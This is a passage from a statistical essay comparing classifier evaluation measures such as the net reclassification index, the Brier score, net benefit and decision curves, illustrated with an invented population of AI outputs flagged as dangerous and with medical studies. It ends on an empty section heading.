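For instance, in the invented population of 1,000 AI outputs, 800 have a 5% chance of being dangerous and 200 have a 30% chance. The useless marker is a random number from 1 to 4. When it is 1, an incorrect new classifier predicts 8% for a lower-risk output and 15% for a higher-risk one. Otherwise it predicts 4% and 35%. The average prediction is still exactly 5% in the lower-risk group and 30% in the higher-risk group.

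Three-quarters of the higher-risk outputs and a quarter of the lower-risk ones move up. The mean of *u* is 0.550 among dangerous outputs and 0.328 among harmless ones, so the category-free NRI is 0.444. The expected AUC stays at 0.722, because the random number only changes the ranking of outputs within a group. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.0800 to 0.0817. The IDI is zero, since the average prediction in each group has not changed.

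A larger test set makes the false conclusion more likely. In the category-free version nearly everyone moves up or down, so the standard error of the NRI is roughly

√(1/number of events + 1/number of non-events).

With 9,581 people and an event rate of 10.2%, the standard error is 0.034. The NRI of 0.129 in the working paper is 3.8 times as large, which makes it highly significant. With 420 people, the standard error would be 0.161 and the same NRI would not be statistically significant. Researchers can normally expect a false effect to shrink towards zero as they collect more data, but here only the uncertainty shrinks.

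### Significance tests and confidence intervals

A correct p-value for the NRI on a test set can still mislead. It tests whether two particular fitted models differ in their NRI, and in the simulation they really did, but researchers usually want to know whether the marker carries information.

Pepe, Janes and Li (2014), in *Net Risk Reclassification P Values*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. Their population had 10,000 people, an event rate of 10.2% and four markers with no predictive ability. They repeatedly drew training sets of 420 people and test sets of 420 or 840. At the usual significance level, a valid test should give a false positive about 5% of the time. The NRI was positive and significant in 63.0% of the training sets and in 18.8% to 34.4% of the test sets. The change in AUC rarely gave false positives, and the likelihood ratio test gave them about 5% of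 the time, as expected. Pepe and colleagues concluded that papers should stop reporting p-values for the NRI.

These studies are small by the standards of machine learning but typical of marker research. A training set of 420 contains about 43 events for estimating five coefficients and an intercept. According to the working paper, the problem is worse when training sets are small and researchers try several markers. The percentages should therefore not be applied to a classifier trained on a million messages, where fitted coefficients are much less noisy.

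The *likelihood ratio test* does better because it is built on a strictly proper score. It asks how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the new model than under the old one. For logistic regression, the test statistic is

2 × (number of people) × (reduction in the mean log score on the training data).

An added marker always reduces the training log score a little, even if it is useless, and the test allows for this. Four useless markers produce a statistic above 9.49 only about 5% of the time, so in a training set of 420, the mean log score would have to fall by more than 0.011 for the result to be significant.

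The AUC's low rate of false positives may partly reflect the test used with it. Researchers often use the DeLong test to compare the AUCs of a model with and without an added marker. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* cites work showing that the test assumes the wrong distribution when the marker is useless. Pepe and her co-authors call its p-values conservative in training data, meaning that they are significant too rarely, which also keeps false positives low. This does not explain the result in the working paper's test sets, where the useless markers lowered the AUC and there was no improvement to detect.

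Critics have also objected to the original formulas for the NRI. *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) raised concerns about the proposed test statistic and its variance. The four people who wrote the working paper were all among its authors. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* (2015) adds that an NRI below 0.01 can be statistically significant, as Pencina himself has discussed. It argues against significance tests and instead proposes a confidence ellipse, which can show the uncertainty in the event and non-event components together.

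In their 2025 paper on estimation, Danielle Enserro and Austin Miller looked for better confidence intervals. They simulated studies of 300 and 2,000 people, with event rates of 10% and 50%, and added a marker of varying strength to a model with an AUC of about 0.7. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times, checked how often a 95% interval contained the true value, and counted 94% to 96% as acceptable.

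| Measure | Share of scenarios and methods with acceptable coverage |
|---|---|
| Change in AUC | 47% |
| Category-free NRI | 44% |
| IDI | 34% |
| Two-category NRI | 9% |
| Three-category NRI | 9% |

The usual intervals, which assume a normal distribution, contained the true value too rarely in 66% of the scenarios. For the IDI and the NRI, this was partly because the standard formulas underestimated the standard error. Enserro and Miller recommend the *percentile bootstrap*, in which the researcher resamples the data with replacement (2,000 times in this study), recalculates the statistic each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. These intervals were usually conservative, containing the true value more than 96% of the time in 73% of scenarios, and were hardly wider than the alternatives.

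The two-category NRI in this study used the base rate as its threshold, the only threshold that makes it semi-proper, but few of its intervals had the right coverage. Being semi-proper restricts which models can score well in expectation, but it does not make the statistic easy to estimate.

Better intervals would reduce the number of useless markers that look like discoveries, but they would not help when someone has exaggerated a classifier's predictions. In the invented population, replacing the true probabilities of 5% and 30% with 0 and 1 gives a category-free NRI of 0.889. Because this is the true population value and not a result of chance, a better interval would only locate it more precisely.

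### Does calibrating first solve the problem?

The main defence appeared in *Statistics in Medicine* directly after Hilden and Gerds's paper. It was *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*, by Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), who included Ben Van Calster as well as Pencina and D'Agostino, who had introduced both statistics. They agreed that calibration matters but, according to Enserro and Miller's summary, argued that maximum likelihood automatically produces predictions that are right on average, so Hilden and Gerds's example does not apply to models fitted that way. They concluded that researchers should make sure their models are calibrated before judging a marker's value.

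The mathematical part of this is correct for the training data. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. In a logistic regression with an intercept, the best choice of intercept satisfies

Σ (*y* − *p*) = 0,

where *y* is each person's outcome and *p* is the prediction. The predictions therefore add up to the observed number of events. In other samples the match is only approximate, and it may fail badly in a hospital with a different base rate.

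Calibration also isn't enough to prevent false gains. Pepe and her co-authors fitted all their models by logistic regression and still found false gains in most test sets. In the example with the random number, predictions were right on average in the whole population and within each risk group, yet the NRI was 0.444. Leening and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that someone could distort a model on purpose, but not to these results.

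A stricter requirement is that, among cases given the same prediction, the observed frequency equals that prediction. This removes the inflation of the IDI completely. For models calibrated in this sense, the discrimination slope equals the scaled Brier score, so the IDI is the difference between two scaled Brier scores. A classifier whose 0s and 1s are corrected to 5% and 30% no longer has any advantage over the true probabilities.

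The NRI does not become safe under the same condition. Suppose that an old classifier distinguishes four levels of risk correctly, and a new one merges the two lower levels and the two higher levels:

| True probability | Outputs | Expected dangerous | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 4.75% |
| 6% | 600 | 36 | 6% | 4.75% |
| 28% | 150 | 42 | 28% | 31% |
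| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 31% |

Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 800 outputs with a new prediction of 4.75%, 38 are dangerous, which is 4.75%. But the new classifier discards information. Its AUC falls from 0.772 to 0.733, its Brier score rises from 0.0781 to 0.0790, and the IDI is −0.010. All three measures correctly show a deterioration.

The category-free NRI is +0.200. Among dangerous outputs, 44 move up and 56 move down, so the event component is −0.120. Among harmless outputs, 594 move down and 306 move up, so the non-event component is +0.320. The 600 outputs at the 6% level largely determine the result, although their predictions fall by only 1.25 percentage points.

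With two categories and a threshold of 5%, the NRI is even higher, at +0.267. The new classifier stops flagging the 600 outputs with a true risk of 6%. Of these, 36 are dangerous and 564 are harmless, or about 16 harmless outputs for each dangerous one. A reviewer with a threshold of 5% accepts up to 19 harmless outputs for each dangerous one, so she would want to read them.

The example also works in reverse. If the two-level classifier is the old one and a new marker lets the developer separate the four levels, the category-free NRI is −0.200. Researchers relying on the NRI would reject a marker that improves both ranking and the Brier score, even though both models are perfectly calibrated. Pencina and colleagues designed the statistic for this kind of comparison.

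Recalibrating on a finite sample adds a further difficulty. Suppose a developer uses a large separate sample to measure the frequency of dangerous outputs in each group, and corrects the classifier that predicts 0 and 1 to match. The corrected predictions might be 4.9% and 30.2%, or 5.1% and 29.8%. Compared with the true probabilities, the first pair has a category-free NRI of 0.889 and the second has −0.889. The NRI is 0 if both predictions are too high or both are too low. The average over many such samples is about zero, but a single study could report 0.889 or −0.889 for a meaningless difference. Enserro and Miller mention a finding by McKeague and Qian that the distribution of the category-free NRI can have two peaks, as one would expect from a statistic that jumps in this way.

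In *Clinical Risk Reclassification at 10 Years*, Cook, Demler and Paynter (2017) review the debate alongside three new papers on calibration and reclassification statistics, and they too treat calibration as necessary for interpreting the results. This is sensible advice for reading a published IDI, but it leaves little reason to calculate a new one. A researcher who has confirmed calibration can instead report the change in the Brier score, which is valid even without that confirmation.

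### Narrower versions

Pencina's later work claims less for the NRI than the original paper did. Pencina and colleagues recommend plotting the relative utility of the old and new models across all thresholds and using the NRI at the base rate to summarise the difference between the highest points of the two curves. This approach does not reward exaggeration. However, the plot already shows that difference, along with the relative utility at thresholds that doctors might actually use.

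In *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, Leening and Pencina (2018) favour a fuller account of how a new model changes the true-positive and false-positive rates, from which readers can calculate the weighted NRI, relative utility or net benefit with weights that suit the situation. They write that the base-rate version of the NRI "may offer a reasonable summary metric" where no meaningful thresholds exist. But using the base rate still sets a threshold, and sets it by how common the disease is, even though a rare disease may be no worse to miss than a common one. The AUC and the Brier score do not require the researcher to pick a single threshold.

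Extensions of the NRI to studies that follow people over time keep the same structure. Enserro and Miller describe a version by Chambless and colleagues that takes a weighted average of the event and non-event components, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The original NRI is twice this average at *w* = 0.5. As with the weighted NRI, researchers can choose *w* to reflect costs and benefits, but 0.5 is not the right choice by default.

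Nancy Cook's defence is more practical. The protocol in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (2018) starts with a likelihood ratio test and an assessment of calibration. The researcher then builds a reclassification table with clinical cut-offs, checks calibration within its cells and calculates the categorical NRI. Decision analysis and net benefit come last. Cook warns that the category-free NRI can mislead.

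This order of steps protects well against useless markers, because the likelihood ratio test would stop about 95% of them before anyone calculated an NRI. It protects less well against an exaggerated estimate of how much a real marker helps. The test in this form compares a regression with an extended version of itself, so someone choosing between two separately trained neural networks cannot use it and would depend on the calibration check and the decision analysis.

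The reclassification table is the strongest part of Cook's case. It shows who moved across which cut-off and whether their observed risk matched their new category. Those counts settled the question in the coronary calcium study, and a researcher who has printed them does not need the NRI.

Cook's protocol also includes an optional *conditional NRI*, calculated only for people at intermediate risk under the old model. The restriction makes sense because doctors are often most uncertain about these people, but it creates its own bias. Suppose that two models are equally good and make different random errors. Among people the old model puts in the middle category, those who later have events tend to have a higher true risk than the rest, so the new model tends to move them up. Whichever model is treated as the new one therefore looks like an improvement, so Cook asks for a bias-corrected version.

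### The current disagreement

Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 measures in a paper that first appeared in 2024, and they rejected the NRI as invalid because it is improper. Van Calster had signed Leening's reply ten years earlier, but the two positions are not direct opposites, because the reply already made calibration a condition for using the NRI.

The verdict is right for the category-free NRI, generally for versions with three or more categories, and for versions with a single threshold that differs from the base rate. It is too broad if it includes the base-rate NRI or a weighted NRI whose weights match the decision threshold, because both are semi-proper. The better objection to those two is that they are redundant, since the true-positive and false-positive rates already contain all the information they provide.

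In their published work, Pencina, Leening and Cook still see a use for some version of the statistic, though none of them now recommends it as sufficient on its own. Enserro and Miller take no firm side, but they advise great care in interpreting the measures and suggest reporting them along with the change in AUC.

Some medical reviewers go further and treat reclassification as required evidence. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* systematically reviews blood tests for patients who have had narrowed heart arteries opened. Its standard for a marker's clinical usefulness includes a better AUC, adequate calibration, correct reclassification as measured by the NRI or IDI, and a net benefit over plausible thresholds. Very few of the studies it covers reported any of these, and none reported all of them.

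## Judging decisions at a chosen threshold

The ordinary NRI gives false positives the wrong weight at most thresholds because it bases that weight on the base rate. *Net benefit* uses the user's chosen threshold instead. Vickers and Elkin introduced it to medicine in 2006, two years before the NRI appeared in print.

### The costs behind a threshold

Suppose that flagging a dangerous output brings a gain *G*, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of dealing with the flag, and that flagging a harmless one costs *H*. If the output has a probability *q* of being dangerous, the expected gain from flagging it is

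*qG* − (1 − *q*)*H*.

This is positive when the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) are greater than *H*/*G*. The sensible threshold *t* is the probability at which flagging and not flagging are equally good, so

*t*/(1 − *t*) = *H*/*G*.

At a threshold of 10%, *H*/*G* is 1/9, so up to nine false positives are acceptable for each true positive. The same formula can convert a stated preference into a threshold. For example, a reviewer who would read 49 harmless outputs to find one dangerous output, but not 50, should set her threshold at 2%.

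People often adopt a risk threshold without working out how it weighs the two kinds of error. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* gives the example of the 7.5% risk suggested as a threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering statins. Using that threshold implies that misclassifying someone who will have the disease is about 12 times worse than misclassifying someone who will not. A doctor who thinks this ratio is too high or too low has a reason to use a different threshold.

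### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives at the price that the threshold implies:

net benefit = (true positives)/*n* − (false positives)/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of cases. The idea is much older than its medical use. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to Peirce, who gave each true positive a profit and each false positive a loss. Dividing his formula by the profit leaves only the ratio of the two, which the threshold supplies.

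In the invented population, the classifier flags the same 200 higher-risk outputs at a threshold of 10% whether it reports the true probabilities (5% and 30%) or the exaggerated ones (0 and 1). The net benefit in both cases is 0.060 − 0.140/9 = 0.044. Using the classifier is therefore worth as much as finding 44 dangerous outputs per 1,000 with no false positives.

A positive net benefit does not mean that anyone needs the classifier, because a simpler policy might do as well. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everything has a net benefit of

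*b* − (1 − *b*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *b* is the base rate. A *decision curve* plots the net benefit of a classifier and of these two policies against the threshold. A few points from the curves for the invented population are enough to show their shape:

| Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive | Flag everything | True probabilities | Exaggerated (0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
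| 2% | 49 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.125 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.800 | 0 | −0.080 |

With the true probabilities, the classifier never does worse than the better of the two simple policies. It adds no value at thresholds of 2%, where it flags everything, and 50%, where it flags nothing. The exaggerated classifier flags the same 200 outputs at every threshold. A reviewer would do better to read everything at a threshold of 2% and nothing at 50%.

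Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains such results by rewriting the formula. If *s* is the share of cases flagged and *o* is the observed event rate among them, then

net benefit = *s*(*o* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

A classifier therefore beats flagging nothing exactly when the event rate among the flagged cases is above the threshold. By a similar calculation, it beats flagging everything exactly when the event rate among the unflagged cases is below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the exaggerated classifier does worse than flagging nothing, because only 30% of the outputs it flags are dangerous. At 2%, it does worse than flagging everything, because 5% of the outputs it leaves unflagged are dangerous.

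ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, passes both tests at its usual threshold of 10%. Of the women it flagged, 72% had a malignant tumour, compared with 6.3% of those it did not flag. Its net benefit was 0.443, against 0.428 for giving every woman the advanced operation. The gap is small because nearly half the women had cancer and the threshold is low, so operating on everyone is a reasonable policy. ADNEX missed 20 malignant tumours but spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation, which is equivalent to detecting about 33 tumours if nine unnecessary operations count as much as one missed tumour.

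### The weighted NRI is a change in net benefit

With *s*₁ again the saving for each event flagged and *s*₂ the saving for each non-event left alone, the formula for two categories is

weighted NRI = *s*₁ × *b* × (change in true-positive rate) − *s*₂ × (1 − *b*) × (change in false-positive rate).

The base rate times the true-positive rate is the number of true positives divided by *n*, and the same holds for non-events and false positives. Now count a true positive as 1 and let the threshold set the other saving, so that *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = *t*/(1 − *t*). The formula becomes

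(change in true positives)/*n* − (change in false positives)/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is the new model's net benefit minus the old model's. Other savings in the same ratio only change the units. The sound form of the two-category NRI is therefore a measure that medicine already had, under a new name. Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, gave an overview of how the NRI relates to decision-analytic measures, and Pencina was one of the authors.

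When the threshold *t* equals the base rate *b*, *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *b*/(1 − *b*), and the change in net benefit is *b* times the ordinary NRI. At any other threshold, the two can have opposite signs. For example, recalibrating ADNEX gave an NRI of −0.198 at the 10% threshold, but net benefit rose slightly, by 0.0015. The recalibrated model flagged 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones, and at this threshold one malignant tumour counts as much as nine benign ones (13 − 105/9 = 1.3).

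In the coronary calcium study, the new model detected 40 more events at the 10% threshold but produced 156 more false positives. Weighting each false positive by 1/9, the odds at that threshold, gives 40 − 156/9 = 22.7 net detections among 5,878 people, and net benefit rose from 0.0016 to 0.0055. Doctors would therefore have to scan about 260 people to gain the equivalent of one extra detected event without false positives. Someone who knows the cost and radiation dose of a scan can decide whether that is worthwhile, but could not decide this from the study's NRI of 0.164. By a rough calculation from the number of people who crossed the threshold, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 38 net detections. Hoessly advises researchers to show such uncertainty on decision curves, for example with bootstrap bands.

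Several medical authors had recommended using the NRI to decide which markers deserve a calculation of net benefit. McGeechan, Macaskill and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption behind this advice by simulation in *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures*. They added a predictor of fixed strength to a model, kept the treatment threshold at a ten-year risk of 20%, and varied the average risk in the population. The AUC rose by 0.04 to 0.05 whatever the average risk. The gain in net benefit was largest when the average risk was about 20%, and smaller at lower and higher average risks. The two-category NRI had two peaks, one at an average risk of about 10% and another above 20%, while the category-free NRI kept rising with the average risk.

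The peak at 10% probably arises because the NRI and the threshold weight true positives against false positives differently. When 10% of people have the event, the NRI counts one true positive as worth nine false positives, but a 20% threshold implies that it is worth only four. In populations with a low average risk, the new predictor moved slightly more people above the threshold, which raised the true-positive rate and lowered the true-negative rate. McGeechan and colleagues advise against using either the AUC or the reclassification measures to choose clinically useful predictors for a particular population.

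### Errors that net benefit cannot detect

Flagging one case with a true probability of *q* changes the expected net benefit by

(1/*n*) × (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The corresponding expression for the NRI contained *q* − *b*, but for net benefit the turning point is the threshold *t*. The true probabilities therefore have the highest expected net benefit, because they flag a case exactly when *q* is at or above *t*. Any predictions on the correct side of the threshold produce the same flags and the same net benefit, so the measure is semi-proper but not strictly proper. At a threshold of 10%, predicting 11% or 100% for the higher-risk outputs would do as well as predicting the correct 30%.

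Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, show how large the undetected errors can be. They simulated a million people, half of them with the disease, and calculated each person's true risk given a single measurement. They then made the predictions overconfident by multiplying the odds by about 2.7 for risks of 30% or more and dividing them by the same number for lower risks. At a threshold of 30%, net benefit stayed at 0.384, while the scaled Brier score fell from 0.372 to 0.289.

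If everyone acts at 30% and nobody uses the probabilities for anything else, this overconfidence is harmless and net benefit should not penalize it. But people facing the same decision may need different thresholds. Zhu and colleagues describe cancer patients considering aggressive surgery. A younger patient, who has more years of life to gain, might choose it at a risk of 10%, and an older one only at 20%. With a predicted risk of 15%, the younger patient would have the operation and the older one would not. If the true risk were 25%, both should have it, but net benefit at the 10% threshold would not reveal the error.

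A decision curve partly solves this problem, since an error that is invisible at one threshold shows up at another. In the table above, the exaggerated probabilities look harmless at 10% and 20% but not at 2% or 50%. Each point on the curve still applies one threshold to the whole population. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, also point out that when two models' curves cross within the range of interest, it is hard to say which model is better without a summary measure.

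### The objection to the Brier score

The Brier score is strictly proper, but Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that it does not measure clinical usefulness. They objected, as Flores and colleagues recount, that the score averages over the full range of thresholds, including some that no clinician would consider plausible. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might use a risk threshold of 5%, 10% or 20%, but not 90%.

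The original paper supported this with simulated tests, and Flores and colleagues generated the data again with a million cases. The base rate was 20%. These are four of the eight strategies:

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
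| Flag everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Flag no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are consistent with a sensitive test that catches 95% of events and flags half the non-events, and a specific test that catches half the events and flags 5% of the non-events. The sensitive test is clearly better at thresholds of 5% and 10%, and the two are about equal at 20%. But the specific test has a far better Brier score, and even flagging no one scores better than the sensitive test.

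Part of the problem is that the Brier score treats a positive or negative result as a predicted probability of 1 or 0. Replacing each result with the observed event rate among the people who received it removes only that part. For the sensitive test, the rates are 32% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one. Its Brier score improves from 0.41 to 0.139, which is now better than the score for flagging no one. But the specific test's score also improves, to 0.117, so even when both tests are perfectly calibrated, the test that is worse at the thresholds doctors use has the better Brier score.

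(The full table should not be trusted in every row. A model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one labelled as underestimating risk, with the same AUC. That should not happen in a million cases if the two models differ only in how they scale the same risks.)

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept that the averaging is a problem, and they use its exact form to repair the score. They start from *regret*, the cost of a classifier's decisions compared with perfect ones. At a threshold of *t*, a false positive costs *t* and a missed event costs 1 − *t*, so the costs have the same ratio as before. Then

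regret = *t* × (false positives)/*n* + (1 − *t*) × (missed events)/*n*.

Regret carries the same information as net benefit, since net benefit = *b* − regret/(1 − *t*). At any one threshold, the classifier with the lower regret has the higher net benefit.

Now take a single event with a prediction of *p* and let the threshold run from 0 to 1. The classifier misses the event at every threshold above *p*, so its total regret is

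∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)²/2.

A non-event with the same prediction becomes a false positive at every threshold up to *p*, and its total regret is

∫₀ᵖ *t* d*t* = *p*²/2.

In both cases the result is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Averaging over all cases shows that regret, integrated uniformly from 0 to 1, is half the Brier score. (The main theorem in Flores and colleagues leaves out the half, although their proof for a restricted range arrives at twice the regret. Zhu and colleagues state the factor. It has no effect on which classifier scores better.)

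The exaggerated classifier in the invented population provides an easy check that the Brier score is twice the average regret. It has 140 false positives and 40 missed events at every threshold, so its average regret is 0.5 × 0.140 + 0.5 × 0.040 = 0.090, and its Brier score is 0.180.

The log score comes from the same integral with a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is large when *t* is near 0 or 1. For an event, the weight turns 1 − *t* into 1/*t*, and the integral from *p* to 1 is −ln *p*. For a non-event, the result is −ln(1 − *p*). These are the log score's penalties, with no factor of one half.

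The integral also makes the objection of Assel and her co-authors precise. For the true probabilities in the invented population, the integrated regret is 0.040, of which 0.0245 comes from thresholds above 30%. The classifier flags nothing at those thresholds, so more than 60% of its Brier score comes from decisions it does not affect. These thresholds also account for 98% of the difference between its score and the exaggerated classifier's. Almost all the rest comes from thresholds below 5%, and between 5% and 30% the two classifiers make identical decisions. A reviewer who needs only flags, and would use only thresholds between 5% and 30%, would therefore be wrong to reject the exaggerated classifier because of its Brier score.

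### Averaging over a plausible range

We can fix this by integrating regret only over the thresholds that someone might use, from *l* to *u*. Flores and colleagues found that this integral can be calculated from two ordinary Brier scores. The first is the score of the predictions after raising any below *l* to *l* and lowering any above *u* to *u*. The second uses the outcomes themselves as predictions, adjusted in the same way, so that 0 becomes *l* and 1 becomes *u*. Subtracting the second score from the first gives twice the regret integrated over the range.

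When probabilities in the invented population are limited to a threshold range of 2% to 20%, the true ones become 5% and 20%, with a Brier score of 0.0820, and the exaggerated ones become 2% and 20%, with a score of 0.0827. The outcomes, limited in the same way, have a score of 0.0644. Subtracting this from each classifier's score, halving the result and dividing by the width of the range gives an average regret of 0.049 for the true probabilities and 0.051 for the exaggerated ones. Flagging nothing has an average regret of 0.089. The difference between the classifiers is now small because the range leaves out the high thresholds, where most of the added regret from exaggeration occurs.

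The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. With an upper limit of 20%, predictions of 30% and 100% are both scored as 20%, so exaggerating a prediction that is already above the limit doesn't change the score. When the true probability lies between the limits, predicting it is the only way to get the best expected score.

For the simulated tests, the bounded Brier score over thresholds from 5% to 20% is 0.12 for the sensitive test, 0.18 for the specific one and 0.35 for flagging no one. It ranks the eight strategies in nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. The exception is flagging everyone, which does well at 5% but loses all its net benefit by 20%. Flores and colleagues have shown that proper scores can take clinical thresholds into account, but they did so by replacing the score that Assel and her co-authors criticised. The objection still applies to anyone who reports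 the ordinary Brier score as a measure of usefulness at low thresholds.

The range of thresholds chosen can change which model performs best. Flores and colleagues found that guidelines and earlier studies used risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% for offering tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer. They compared two logistic regressions and two XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on data from an American screening consortium. They had adjusted one of the XGBoost models for a threshold of 2%.

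| | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost adjusted for 2% | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model performs worst over all thresholds but best over the plausible ones. This supports using it to decide whom to offer tamoxifen, but not presenting its estimate to a woman as her risk, since the ordinary scores indicate that its estimates are poor outside the plausible range.

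### Weighting the thresholds

A range has hard edges, so a threshold of 3% counts fully and one of 3.1% not at all. Zhu and colleagues use a smooth weight instead. Their *weighted Brier score* is

∫₀¹ regret(*t*) × *w*(*t*) d*t*,

where *w* describes how common each threshold is among the people who will use the model. A uniform weight returns half the ordinary Brier score. If the weight is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, the score is strictly proper, so it can detect exaggeration that net benefit at a single threshold misses.

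The simulation with a million people also compared the original model with another calibrated model that had the same AUC and Brier score but separated people less well at low risks. The weight in the last row is a beta distribution that peaks at a threshold of 20%.

| | Original model | Original model, made overconfident | Less useful at low thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
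| Scaled Brier score | 0.372 | 0.289 | 0.372 |
| Net benefit at 30% | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.327 |
| Weighted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.096 |

Only the weighted score separates all three models. It rates the overconfident model slightly worse than the original, which is reasonable if most patients have low thresholds, because its exaggerated probabilities then rarely change a decision.

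To choose the weight, Zhu and colleagues suggest showing doctors a set of patients with their estimated risks, asking whom they would treat, and building the distribution of thresholds from the answers. Flores and colleagues object that experts can usually name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds but not how tightly thresholds cluster between them, which is needed to specify a beta distribution. In practice the choice may matter little. With data from a prostate cancer study, the models ranked in the same order under two weights that both peaked at 12.5% but differed in spread, though the order changed under weights centred on higher thresholds. An evaluator can try several plausible ranges or weights, and needs to argue for one only if the ranking changes.

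The same kind of average can also serve as a training objective. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) build scoring systems in which each feature adds or subtracts a whole number of points, chosen to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at preset thresholds. Maximising this sum does not fix the exact probabilities, so they then adjust the probabilities to match the event rates in the training data. They prove that this can be done without lowering the area under the net benefit curve.

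### One threshold, a range or a fixed budget

Researchers rarely choose a measure based on the decision it is meant to inform. In the survey of 2,610 conference papers from 2024, Flores and colleagues found accuracy in 55.8% of the papers with binary classifiers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% of those at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% used the AUC and 33.6% used accuracy. Repeating the analysis with a second, stronger language model showed the same pattern. People also checked a handful of papers by hand and found that the counts for accuracy and the AUC were reliable, while those for some other measures depended more on judgement.

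Accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, is 1 minus twice the regret at a threshold of 50%, provided that the classifier also flags at 50%. The AUC has a stranger connection to regret, which the statistician David Hand described in 2009. For a calibrated classifier,

AUC = 1 − (average regret)/(2*b*(1 − *b*)),

where the average runs over thresholds distributed like the classifier's own predictions. In the invented population, 80% of the predictions are 5% and 20% are 30%. Regret is 0.045 at a threshold of 5% and 0.070 at 30%, so the average is 0.050, and the AUC is 1 − 0.050/0.18 = 0.722. The costs of errors play no part in choosing those two thresholds. They follow from how the classifier happens to spread its predictions, and a different classifier would have its AUC calculated with different ones.

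When each case can be decided on its own and the relative harms of false positives and false negatives are settled, net benefit at the chosen threshold is the natural measure, along with the numbers of true and false positives used to calculate it. Using ADNEX at a 10% threshold is an example. The threshold has to reflect real harms because, as Hoessly warns, net benefit at an arbitrary threshold is arbitrary too.

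If the costs are uncertain or differ between users, a decision curve shows whether one classifier is better at every threshold in the plausible range. If the curves cross, a bounded or weighted Brier score can determine which classifier is better overall. The bounded log score does the same but gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the threshold, which may suit a range from 0.1% to 10%. The ordinary Brier score makes sense when nobody can rule out any threshold, or when people will use the probabilities for purposes the evaluator cannot foresee.

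A fixed review budget changes the problem, because flagging one case then means not flagging another. Suppose a team can read exactly *K* outputs a day. If it finds *T* dangerous ones, the other *K* − *T* are false positives, and

net benefit = (*T* − *Kt*)/(*n*(1 − *t*)).

With *K*, *n* and *t* fixed, the share of the *K* flags that are correct, the share of all events found and net benefit all increase with *T*, the number of correct flags. They therefore rank classifiers in the same order, and calibration doesn't affect the comparison. With a budget of 100 outputs, the team reads 100 outputs from the higher-risk group whether it uses the true or the exaggerated probabilities, and it can expect 30 of them to be dangerous. The AUC is a reasonable summary if the budget varies and nobody knows it in advance.

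A ranking is enough only if the budget is what limits how many outputs the team reads. With time for 300 outputs, the team would read all 200 in the higher-risk group and 100 from the lower-risk group, and would expect to find only 5 dangerous ones among those 100. Someone with a threshold of 10% would not consider those 100 worth reading. To know that she should stop at 200, she needs probabilities to compare with her threshold, which a ranking alone does not provide.

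## How to check and repair calibration

A reviewer who compares predicted probabilities with her threshold needs them to be well calibrated, at least near that threshold. Hoessly explains that a classifier that overestimates risk can do worse at a high threshold than flagging nothing, and one that underestimates risk can do worse at a low threshold than flagging everything.

An evaluator can check for both errors using labelled cases. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. *Mean* calibration requires the average prediction to equal the event rate. *Weak* calibration also requires predictions to have the right spread, neither too extreme nor too cautious. *Moderate* calibration requires the observed frequency to match the prediction at every predicted value, and *strong* calibration requires this for every combination of predictor values.

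### Level and spread

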